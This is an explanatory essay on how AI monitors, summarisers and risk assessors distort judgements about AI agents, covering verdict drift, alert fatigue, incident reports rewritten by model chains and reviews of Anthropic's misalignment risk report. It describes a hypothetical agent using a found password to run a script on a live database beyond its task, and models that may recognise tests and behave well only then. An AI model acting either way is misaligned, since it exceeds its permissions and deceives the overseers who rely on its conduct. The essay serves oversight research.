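| 90% "no" | "No" | −0.113 | "No" became 11.3 points less common |
| Half "yes", half "no" | "No" | −0.101 | "No" became 10.1 points less common |
| 90% "yes" | "Yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" became 5.3 points more common |

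After all three histories, the models answered "yes" more often. The paper's headline figure, a five-point shift towards "no", comes from averaging the scores as if they all measured change in the same direction. When the direction is counted consistently, "no" became about nine points less common on average.

Two other results in the paper are consistent with the formula. One appendix lists five borderline comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate in all ten fresh conversations. After ten verdicts that were mostly "no", the model called each comment appropriate all ten times, and each has a score of −1. Temkit also measured how likely two models judging code were to begin their answers with "yes". The probabilities started at 13% and 14% and rose after every history tested, including those that were mostly "no".

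The 1.52 ratio only compares the sizes of the changes, because Temkit calculated it after dropping the plus and minus signs. Verdicts changed more after mostly-"no" histories, but on average they moved towards approval. This may be a contrast effect, in which a mediocre piece of code looks better after nine terrible ones. A growing preference for the word "yes", which was always the favourable answer, could also explain the result. Either way, if the question "Is this log safe?" is repeated many times in one conversation, an overseer might start to miss problems, whereas the paper's interpretation would lead its operator to expect false alarms.

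The finding that history matters doesn't depend on which way the answers shift. For 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history, the most common answer differed from the one in a fresh conversation (29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals). Chance probably explains only a small part of this, because repeated fresh conversations gave the same answer about 97% of the time. Conversation length isn't the main cause either, because the shift shrank from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B when Temkit replaced the earlier verdicts with trivia questions.

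Temkit's main remedy is to start a fresh conversation for every case, which works whichever way earlier cases would bias the answer. The second-best advice is to mix good and bad cases and expect some drift towards "no". That is harder to rely on, because the balanced histories produced a drift towards "yes".

An earlier score for the *same* case has a more predictable effect. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that seven of eight judge models moved their ratings towards a previous score that appeared in the prompt. In the hospital study, Zeng and Zhang told Qwen3-8B that its previous estimate had been either 10% or 90%, and its new estimates differed by 26 points on identical medical evidence. Some influence would be reasonable if the old estimate contained useful information, but when the model saw its real earlier estimate, its next one was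 less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error also increased in all seven other models Zeng and Zhang tested.

Warning the model that its earlier estimate might be out of date increased its errors slightly further. An overseer that follows an agent for several hours needs to know what happened earlier, but the operator could pass on those events without the earlier verdicts.

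### When reviewers stop reading the flags

The cost rule gives every false alarm the same weight and assumes that reviewers always recognise a real problem. Both assumptions fail when there are too many flags. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They could not deal with 67% of them and said that 83% were false. Vectra AI sells products for reducing such alerts, so its figures may be high. Separate research in hospitals has found that between 85% and 99.4% of alarms are invalid, depending on the study.

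People respond to frequent false alarms by ignoring whole categories of alert, which is often sensible because most alerts in those categories have always been false. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes reviewers who received thousands of alerts a day about health data. They gave up on the alerts and went back to reviewing the data by hand, and they missed important events, especially in smaller regions. They also couldn't tell whether a day with few alerts was calm or the threshold was wrong.

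Slight reviewer fatigue can cancel the benefit of a stricter monitor. In the example with 100,000 transcripts, suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the real problems among the calmer monitor's 2,088 flags. They stop 85.5 problems on average. The stricter monitor sends them 4,091 flags. If the extra work lowers their recognition rate to 90%, they again stop 85.5 problems, after reading almost twice as many transcripts. At 85%, more problems get through than with the calmer monitor. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly people lose attention when reviewing flags from AI overseers, but an organisation could find out by slipping known problems into the queue.

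To limit fatigue, reviewers can read a fixed number of cases each day, starting with the most suspicious, instead of every case above a threshold. If the monitor inflates all its odds equally, this does no harm because the same cases stay at the top. But overweighting incriminating evidence still fills the list with alarming events that have good explanations, like the password attempt, and pushes down milder signs that nobody has explained.

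## Incident records that pass through several models

Once a reviewer has confirmed a flag, few people open the log again. One model may write a case note from the log, another condense a week of case notes into a digest, and a third turn the digest into a briefing for managers. If each step gives slightly more weight to bad news, the briefing could be badly distorted. But experiments on repeated rewriting suggest that the distortion does not always grow steadily, and that the last step can also make a serious event sound harmless.

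### One incident in four documents

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to test a script on a copy of its price database, but the agent runs it on the live database. The log contains four facts that make the incident more serious and four that make it less serious.

| Aggravating | Mitigating |
|---|---|
| The agent changed a live system | No data left the company's network |
| It got in with an old password it found in a file | An engineer revoked its access after 11 minutes |
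| Customers saw 340 wrong prices | A backup restored every price before anyone ordered |
| It may have read a table of customer addresses | The agent reported its own mistake |

Three models then shorten the story in turn.

| Document | Text | Aggravating facts | Mitigating facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case note | An agent used an old password to run a script on the live database and may have read customer addresses. An engineer revoked its access after 11 minutes. No data left the network. | 3 | 2 |
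| Weekly digest | An agent used an old password to enter the live database and read customer addresses. An engineer has revoked its access. | 3 | 1 |
| Briefing | An agent broke into a live database and read customer addresses. | 2 | 0 |

The log describes a contained mistake, and someone who read it would probably delete the old password and keep test scripts away from the live system. A manager who read only the briefing would think there had been a data breach, and might warn customers and shut down every agent. The worst change was in the digest, where the model dropped "may have" and so stated a possibility as a fact.

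Losing the other kind of fact leads to the opposite mistake. The briefing could have read, "An agent reported a pricing error, and a backup restored every price. No data left the network." All of that is true, but the manager would close the case while the old password still worked.

### Three passes at a steady rate

Suppose each model keeps 60% of the aggravating facts in the text it receives and 50% of the mitigating ones. If a log has equal numbers of both, the expected ratio after *n* passes is:

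aggravating ÷ mitigating = (0.6 ÷ 0.5)^*n* = 1.2^*n*

The ratio of the survival rate of aggravating facts to that of mitigating facts is 1.2 after one pass, 1.44 after two and about 1.73 after three. After three passes, only 21.6% of the aggravating facts and 12.5% of the mitigating ones are left, so the average ratio is a poor description of individual briefings. If a record starts with four facts of each kind and each fact survives independently, about 36% of briefings would contain only aggravating facts and 16% only mitigating ones.

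Much of that one-sidedness would occur even without bias. If the models kept 55% of both kinds, 25% of briefings would be purely alarming and another 25% purely reassuring. A manager would get a one-sided account about half the time with or without the bias, which mostly affects whether that account is alarming or reassuring.

### Where repeated rewriting settles

The steady rate is an assumption, and three experiments give reasons to doubt it. In the oldest, Perez and colleagues had six models rewrite 20 texts over chains of 50 steps. The models had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it, with five chains for each combination. To find where a property such as sentiment was heading, they fitted a line:

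final value = intercept + slope × initial value

If the slope is between −1 and 1, repeating the process moves the sentiment towards a fixed value, intercept ÷ (1 − slope), called an attractor. Its strength is 1 − slope. For example, with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.4, the attractor is 0.5. After one pass, a gloomy text moves from −0.5 to 0.1 and a cheerful one from 0.9 to 0.66.

Toxic language disappeared quickly under all three instructions. Sentiment changed little when the models only had to rephrase, and became more positive in the two looser tasks. These results don't support the idea that text grows more negative as it passes through a chain of models. But Perez and colleagues measured tone, and the agent's briefing could lose every mitigating fact and still sound neutral.

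*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much factual accuracy texts lose through repeated translation. Small models translated English texts into another language and back for 100 rounds, and another model checked what share of the statements in each version the original supported. With Llama 3.1 8B and news articles, that share fell by an average of 0.4 percentage points per round through French and 1.8 through Thai. The largest average fall was 4 points per round, for Mistral 7B and book summaries translated through Thai. A share can't fall by 4 points for more than 25 rounds, so that figure must mainly describe the early rounds.

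In more complicated chains, with several languages and models per round, the supported share fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 within ten rounds and was 0.04 after a hundred. When the models rephrased English texts instead, the loss was steadier and had not clearly levelled off by the end.

The translations also changed facts, which the 60-and-50 calculation doesn't account for. One article was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his lorry and wrecked a passing car. After 50 rounds of translation through Thai, the text included an explosion and a bus that had received compensation. A chain of summaries could introduce a false aggravating fact in the same way, though current models translate much better than these did.

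Ghafouri and Ferrara used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and an instruction closer to summarising, which told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They tracked 26 details of an invented news story about library renovations through 100 passes, and repeated the chain 100 times. On average, 8.8 details (34%) survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 passes.

The details that survived were mostly the place, sums of money and quantities. Half of the hedged statements were gone after one pass, and quotations and percentages disappeared within a few passes. Which kinds of facts last therefore matters more than how much is lost in the first pass. The table compares three possible chains that start with the same 60% and 50%, given ten facts of each kind.

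| Ratio of aggravating to mitigating facts | Steady rates | 4 aggravating and 2 mitigating facts always survive | 3 of each always survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 pass | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| After 2 passes | 1.44 | 1.49 | 1.20 |
| After 3 passes | 1.73 | 1.74 | 1.12 |
| After many passes | Grows without limit | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The same bias in the first summary can therefore grow, level off or disappear. An organisation that tests only its case notes can't tell which will happen in its briefings, so it would have to count the facts in those as well.

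Chains of incident reports may also keep losing facts for longer than the library story did. Ghafouri and Ferrara set no length limit, and their texts stopped shrinking at about 50 words. A digest has to be shorter than the case notes it covers, and a briefing shorter than the digest, so the model has to cut something at each step.

What a model cuts may depend on what else is in the text. In another of their experiments, a text about a housing or free-speech dispute contained two strong arguments and two weak ones. The final versions kept 25% of the key content of the strong arguments and 14% of that of the weak ones, but kept arguments for and against the proposal equally well. When each argument was passed along separately, its strength made little difference. A reassuring detail such as "the agent reported its own mistake" might survive in a report of its own but be cut from one that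 also mentions a stolen password. That would look like a negativity bias, although the model might only be favouring whatever seems most important.

### When "may have" disappears

In the shop's digest, a lost qualifier did as much damage as the lost facts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, studied this kind of loss in 4,900 summaries of research papers and abstracts by ten models. They looked for three changes that make a finding broader than the original:

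- A statement about some cases becomes one about a whole category.
- The past tense becomes the present.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

As an incident report passes through several models, "The agent ignored the restriction in 3 of 200 test runs" might become "The agent ignores restrictions", and then "Stop using this agent".

The odds of such broad claims were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. This is usually reported as "nearly five times", but it is a ratio of odds, not of the number of summaries with broad claims. If 40% of the human summaries contained a broad claim, for example, 76% of the models' summaries would, which is less than twice as many. The results varied widely between models. For abstracts, the Claude models' summaries were not significantly broader than the originals, while Llama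 3.3 70B's had 39 times the odds of a broad claim.

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with simply asking for a summary. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact figures may no longer apply, but the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

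A model that drops "in 3 of 200 test runs" from a failure would presumably drop it from a success too. Incidents still end up looking worse, because most of the qualifiers in incident reports are attached to accusations. Investigators write "may have read" and "possibly sent" about suspicions they haven't confirmed, but they often have firmer evidence of containment, such as the time at which someone revoked access. Suppose a report contains eight hedged accusations and two hedged reassurances, and a model drops half of the hedges at random. On average, four accusations and one reassurance will then be stated as fact, which makes the incident look worse than it did in the original report.

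Firm statements may change too. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners through their chains, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point scale of certainty, and all ended near 4.4. If single sentences behave like these whole texts, a tentative accusation would become firmer and a firm reassurance weaker, and both changes would make the shop's incident look worse. In a report with a proven theft and a tentative claim that nobody used the data, the same shift toward the middle would make the incident look less serious than it was.

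The audit of AI browsers shows both kinds of loss in ordinary summaries. Xia and colleagues read 159 neutral articles whose summaries were more negative in all three browsers, and 70 articles without fear whose summaries all introduced it. The browsers usually condensed the criticism, weakened the hedging and largely dropped the mitigating context. In one case only the order changed. The article opened with firefighters having a fire under control, while the summaries opened with the fire breaking out. Xia and colleagues chose these articles because their summaries had become more negative, so the examples show how this happens but can't be used to estimate how often. Across the whole audit, summaries were usually calmer than the articles.

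A simple experiment could distinguish negativity bias from a general tendency to drop qualifiers. Researchers would add "may have" to a random half of the good facts and a random half of the bad facts in a set of reports, then count how often the summaries drop it from each group. Equal rates would mean that the tendency is general. A higher rate for bad facts would be evidence of negativity bias.

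### Models that build incident databases

Summaries of incidents also end up in public databases, which researchers and governments use to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. The AI Incident Database relies on human editors and had 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories into incidents, hazards that could lead to harm, and unrelated events. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

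Part of that difference comes from how incidents are counted. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later can become a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for 2025 cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

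Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm. Its estimate rose from 2 conversations in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries about chatbots in general. Their own rough estimate, based on OpenAI's figures and usage data, was that harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million while all conversations about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went badly would then have fallen from 60% to 33%, but anyone who looked only at the database would have concluded that chatbots had become thousands of times more dangerous.

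Several research teams have used models to classify incidents, and some have compared the results with people's:

- Mengesha and colleagues found that their model differed from human assessors no more than the assessors differed from each other, but they tested only two questions, too few to establish that it is as good.
- Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, had a model identify how organisations responded to incidents, using 9,705 database entries. They expect this method to become more reliable as language models improve.
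- In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks each incident involved. Its first agreement with people was "substantial" but below the researchers' target, so they tightened the prompt.
- *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three models vote on the category of 6,639 incidents and treated their agreement as a sign of confidence. Models trained on similar text may share a bias, however, and would then agree on the same mistakes.

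High agreement between a model and a person suggests that the model is generally accurate, but it doesn't rule out a negativity bias. Suppose the two label 100 news stories as incidents or hazards and disagree about 10. If the model calls all 10 incidents and the person calls them hazards, the model's labels overstate the harm. If five disagreements go each way, the labels don't lean toward the more serious category overall. Agreement is 90% in both cases, so researchers should also report the direction of the disagreements.

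Even a perfect classifier would produce a grim database, because it would be classifying news reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that the news over-represents sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The databases therefore also miss a good deal of harm: a fatal self-driving car crash is very likely to be included, but a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably isn't.

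Researchers need complete records, such as the crash reports that carmakers must file with a regulator, to separate journalists' bias from the model's. Suppose 20% of crashes reported to the regulator injured someone, compared with 80% of those in the news and 90% of those in a database that a model compiled from the news. Journalists' choices would account for the rise from 20% to 80%, which retraining the model would not change, and the model would account for the rise from 80% to 90%.

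News reports also tend to miss mitigating facts that emerge later. Popchanovska and colleagues used one article per entry, and an article can't mention a repair made after it was published. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that links new reports to incidents already in the AI Incident Database. The software is meant to save the editors work, but it could also help them add such facts and avoid counting an incident twice.

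### When the briefing is too calm

The strongest evidence of a calming effect comes from the last step of Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, when they asked the model to share the text with a human reader. The chains started with social media posts about a change of job, each expressing one emotion, and another model judged which emotion was dominant after every ten passes. Before the last step, anxiety and anger had remained almost intact through 100 passes between models.

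| Original emotion | Still dominant after 100 passes | Still dominant after the rewrite for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |

Most of the texts that stopped being anxious or angry became hopeful. In the library story, the same request barely changed the number of facts that survived, so the rewrite seems to affect mood more than content. A model may rewrite an incident report more soberly, since incident reports don't call for encouragement the way posts about a new job do. But a briefing is the kind of document that a model rewrites for a person, so an engineer's alarm about the old password could be lost there even after the case note and the digest had kept it.

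A chain of models can drop mitigating facts in one step and expressions of alarm in another, so an organisation can't correct these distortions by telling every model to be less negative. That instruction might restore the balance in the digest but make the briefing understate the problem even more.

### A summary with two lists

A more reliable remedy is to give the model a form in which it has to look for both kinds of fact. For the shop's incident, the form might be:

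| Field | Entry | Log lines |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The agent ran a test script on the live price database | 112 |
| Aggravating | It used an old password from a file | 97 |
| Aggravating | Customers saw 340 wrong prices | 115–131 |
| Mitigating | An engineer revoked its access after 11 minutes | 148 |
| Mitigating | No data left the network | 160 |
| Not established | Whether it read customer addresses | 121 |

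The last field keeps suspicions separate from facts. A model can easily drop "may have" from a sentence, but to turn a suspicion into a fact here, it would have to move the entry to another field, which a reviewer would notice more easily. The line numbers should be links so that anyone who doubts an entry can check it in seconds.

Specific rules of this kind seem more promising than a general request for accuracy, which backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. Mohamed and colleagues found that a detailed prompt forbidding the model to add, omit or change anything preserved more facts than a short prompt. However, they tested translation, which, unlike summarizing, doesn't require leaving anything out.

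The digest and the briefing should both come from the log or the completed form, not from each other. At the rates assumed earlier, a briefing written directly from the log would keep 60% of the aggravating facts and 50% of the mitigating ones, instead of 21.6% and 12.5%, and the ratio between the two would stay at 1.2. A very short briefing would still lose more, so it should at least include the most important entry from each list and anything not yet established.

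A model may fill an empty field in the form with something trivial, such as the agent's polite tone, so the form should allow it to write "none found". Some incidents have no mitigating facts, and a briefing that gives a false impression of balance would be as misleading as one that leaves out the engineer who revoked the agent's access.

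## Severity and probability in model-written risk assessments

An incident record covers only what has already happened. An organisation deciding whether to keep using an agent also needs to know what could go wrong, how badly and how often, and it may ask a model to write that assessment. A negativity bias could lead the model to overstate the risks. But the more serious danger may be that the model rates small and large harms so similarly that a catastrophe ranks below a nuisance.

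### Four steps and how each can lean

Suppose a hospital asks a model to assess an agent that would book and move patients' appointments. The model has to list the harms the agent might cause, rate how severe each one would be, estimate how often it would happen, and combine the results. If severity is measured in hours of staff time, the last step is a sum:

expected harm per year = sum of (hours lost each time × times per year)

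At the first step, a biased model might list fifteen ways for the agent to fail and overlook the clerks' mistakes that the agent would prevent. A long list inflates the estimated risk only if the model gives every item at least a token frequency. Suppose it splits "books the wrong patient" into five variants and assigns each the lowest frequency it considers, once a year. A harm that happens once a year is then counted as happening five times a year.

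If the model rates every harm as 1.5 times as severe as it is, the order of the harms stays the same, and the hospital will still fix the right problem first. The bias matters when someone weighs the harms against the benefits. An agent that saves 400 hours a year and loses 300 is worth having, but it won't seem so if the model puts the loss at 450.

The frequency estimate could drift upwards even if the agent never changed. The small model that estimated which patients would need a ventilator reacted more to strong signs of worsening than to strong signs of improvement. A model that treated an agent's record this way would raise its estimate more after a bad week than it would lower it after an equally informative good week.

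When it combines the results, a model may let the worst item dominate its overall judgment, as Rozin and Royzman's negativity dominance would predict. Smaller errors from the earlier steps also multiply. If duplicate items, overrated severity and overrated frequency each inflate the total by half, the final figure is about 3.4 times the correct one, although no single error looks extreme. Errors can also cancel, so the hospital can't judge the steps by checking the total. For example, a model that overrates severity by half and underrates frequency by a third still gets the right total.

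### A catastrophe that scores four times a nuisance

Suppose the agent double-books patients 100 times a year, and each double booking takes up one hour of staff time. About once in five years, it also wipes the whole appointment system, which takes 1,000 hours to rebuild. On average, the double bookings take up 100 hours a year and the wipes 200, so the wipes, though rarer, deserve twice as much attention.

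Now suppose the model rates severity the way models rated sums of money one at a time, with a score proportional to size^0.2. Since 1,000^0.2 is about 4, a harm 1,000 times worse scores only four times as high. On a scale from 0 to 10, the double booking might get 2 and the wiped system 8. Both scores look reasonable, but when the hospital multiplies them by frequency, the double bookings come to 200 and the wiped system to 1.6. The double bookings then appear to matter 125 times as much as the wiped system, when they should matter half as much.

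The table shows how the ranking depends on the exponent. The score for one double booking is set to 1, so the double bookings total 100 whatever the exponent.

| Exponent | Score for the wiped system | Multiplied by 0.2 a year | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.8 | Double bookings |
| 0.50 | 32 | 6.3 | Double bookings |
| 0.87 | 407 | 81 | Double bookings |
| 0.90 | 501 | 100 | Tie |
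| 0.98 | 871 | 174 | Wiped system |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 200 | Wiped system |

A negativity bias would not correct this. Telling the model to take harm more seriously might raise both scores by half, but the double bookings would still rank first. The total would also still be too low. With an exponent of 0.2, it is about 101 hours instead of 300, and raising it by half brings it only to about 151. An assessment can therefore exaggerate every minor harm it lists and still put the total harm far too low.

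The exponent of 0.2 comes from ratings of how it would feel to win or lose up to £12, so applying it to harms is an inference. A model may still rate losing every appointment as far worse than one double booking. The calculation also assumes that somebody multiplies the scores by the frequencies, which is natural with a table of severities and likelihoods, but a model writing in prose might never do it. The bunching of scores in risk assessments is therefore a hypothesis, but it is important and easy to test.

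### Rating harms side by side

Reversing the formula is an unreliable way to correct the scores. With an exponent of 0.2, the hospital would divide one score by the other and raise the result to the fifth power, so scores of 8 and 2 would become a ratio of 1,024. The fifth power magnifies small differences in the scores. If the model could as easily have scored the disaster at 7.5 or 8.5, the disaster could be anywhere from about 740 to 1,390 times as bad as the double booking. The exponents for money also varied between models, from 0.01 to 0.37, so a correction fitted to one model would be badly wrong for another.

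Getting better scores in the first place seems more promising. The joint ratings that Marks and Vollberg collected were nearly proportional, and the exponents reached 0.98 or 0.99 for changes in stock prices. Most of the joint exponents are high enough to correctly rank the wiped system first, except Kimi K2.5's exponent of 0.87 for losses of money.

Leaving the model's earlier ratings in the conversation helped much less. Even for stocks, the exponents then averaged only 0.52 to 0.68, and individual runs varied from nearly proportional to nearly flat. One likely reason is that the earlier ratings were too close together to give the model a good scale for comparison.

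One remedy worth testing is to have the model rate all the harms together, alongside a few fixed examples whose severity people have agreed on. For the hospital, one double booking could count as 1, a cancelled day of clinics as 50 and a week without any bookings as 1,000. The scale must have no upper limit. If it stopped at 10 and the week without bookings scored 10, a proportional score for the double booking would be 0.01, which a model using whole numbers would round to zero. Where a harm has a natural unit, such as hours or pounds, it is simpler to ask for an estimate in that unit than for a score.

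Researchers could describe failures of one system that affect the same number of people but last from 1 minute to 1,000 minutes. They would have the model rate the failures alone, together, and together with the fixed examples, then fit an exponent to each set of ratings. The sums in the money experiment differed by a factor of only 60, so nobody knows whether joint ratings stay proportional over a wider range. Some of the descriptions should contain no numbers, because GPT-5 nano mostly copied the amount of money as its rating.

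How high the exponent needs to be depends on the harms. The rarer and larger harm ranks correctly only if:

exponent > log(ratio of frequencies) ÷ log(ratio of sizes)

The double bookings are 500 times as frequent and the wiped system is 1,000 times as large, so the exponent has to exceed 0.90. For a harm a million times as large as a double booking, with expected damage still twice that of the double bookings, it has to exceed 0.95. Ratings therefore have to be most accurate for the worst harms, for which a model also has the fewest examples to compare.

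### Leaning one way or failing to tell cases apart

Proportional ratings are of little use if they don't distinguish dangerous projects from safe ones. This fault is different from a negative slant and needs a different remedy. Suppose 10 of 100 projects go wrong. One model gives every project a 10% chance of failure, which matches the overall rate but doesn't show which projects are dangerous. Another gives 60% to each of the 10 that fail and 30% to each of the 90 that don't, so it separates the two groups even though its average of 33% is too high.

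| | Same forecast for all | Gloomy but discerning |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast (true rate 10%) | 10% | 33% |
| Ranks a failing project above a sound one | Never, always a tie | Always |
| Average squared error | 0.090 | 0.097 |

The negatively biased model overestimates the risk more than threefold, but anyone who checked its record could convert its 60% and 30% estimates into the correct probabilities. The other model is unbiased but provides no information beyond the average risk. Yet it scores slightly better on squared error, a common measure of forecast accuracy. An organisation should therefore assess a model's bias separately from how well it ranks risks, since a combined score can favour the less useful model.

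Researchers who compared models' ratings with outcomes or expert labels have found errors in both directions. The ventilator model tended to predict bad outcomes and also ranked patients poorly. Before researchers steered it towards fear, the earthquake-inspection model missed most of the unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms, so it leaned towards optimism, at least in its threshold for calling a building unsafe.

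Software security, medical triage and criminal justice look like good places for more such comparisons, because somebody eventually records what happened. But these records can be misleading or incomplete. If a model rates a patient as urgent and the doctors act on it, the patient may recover, and a justified warning would look like a false alarm. Courts can learn whether a defendant reoffends only after releasing them, so the cases with the highest ratings may have no outcome to compare. Having the model rate old cases that people decided without its help avoids the first problem but not the second.

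### What TASTE measures

When nobody can check a judgement against an outcome, researchers have to rely on experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

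The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the 92 pairs, or about 55, where guessing would get 46. No other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree on 77%, based on drawing a score for each proposal from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion. The gap is uncertain because each model's margin of error is about ten points either way. The pairs are also unusually clear. Before discussion and without filtering, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time.

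Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test of judgement, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

These results are not evidence for or against a negativity bias, because the test measures only whether a model prefers the right proposal in each pair. A model that marked every proposal down by two points would still choose the same winners. The same data could be used to check for the bias, since the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and, in one version of the test, the models did too. If a model's average score were well below the researchers' average for the same proposals, that would indicate a negativity bias.

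Some of the errors came from using the wrong standard. The researchers and the models were both told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models often judged by that anyway. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, the model got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, far below chance. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Similarly, a model asked "Could this agent leak patient data?" might give the most weight to harms that fit the question. If its assessment then listed mostly leaks, that would reflect the question's wording more than the risks the agent poses.

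Rating harms side by side may correct how a model uses the scale without helping it judge which case is worse. Fable 5 did almost as well scoring proposals one at a time (58%) as comparing them (60%). Adding examples of researchers' preferences to the prompt helped only some models, and Baig and colleagues noticed that models often used them for shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. The hospital's fixed examples could invite the same kind of shortcut if, say, every severe one mentioned patient records. The order of two proposals also shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, so the hospital should shuffle its list and average several runs.

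### Official assessments that reassure too much

Human institutions have their own biases when they write risk assessments, and these can favour reassurance. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its *Risk Report* in August 2026. The report is a useful case because outside experts reviewed it. One part argues that there is a low risk from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.

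Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

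So the rating may well have been right even though the case for it was too weak. The reason for a rating still matters because it determines how long the rating holds. Risk that is low because of good safeguards could stay low as models improve, but if it is low because the model has limited ability, the rating no longer holds when a more capable model arrives.

Other parts of the company's assessments have had similar problems. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was "very low". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR also found it plausible that the models had already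 crossed the company's early warning threshold. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a plainer error, in which Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company revised its earlier rating for the worse after finding the gap.

An assessment can also be too reassuring if it treats overlapping evidence as independent. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Suppose the chance of such misalignment would otherwise be 20%, and each argument cuts the odds by two-thirds. If the arguments are independent, the chance falls to 0.3%. If they all depend on tests that a model could recognise and behave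 well in, they may amount to little more than one argument, and the chance is nearer 8%. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that summarised the case as "four lines of evidence agree" would make it sound stronger than it is.

Past outcomes do little to show who is right about such small probabilities. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be about a 12% chance of twenty years without one, so even that record could not firmly distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that developers may simply have trained their models to do well on the existing tests.

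A sceptical model could still be useful as a reviewer. Anthropic's report includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", and in that role a negative lean might offset a company's interest in good news. But a reviewer that objects to every claim is as uninformative as one that approves them all. An organisation could test its reviewer by taking an assessment with eight claims, secretly replacing the evidence for two of them with weaker evidence, and having the model rate how well each claim is supported. The average rating would show how harsh the model is, and the difference between the ratings for the two weakened claims and the other six would show whether its objections are informative.
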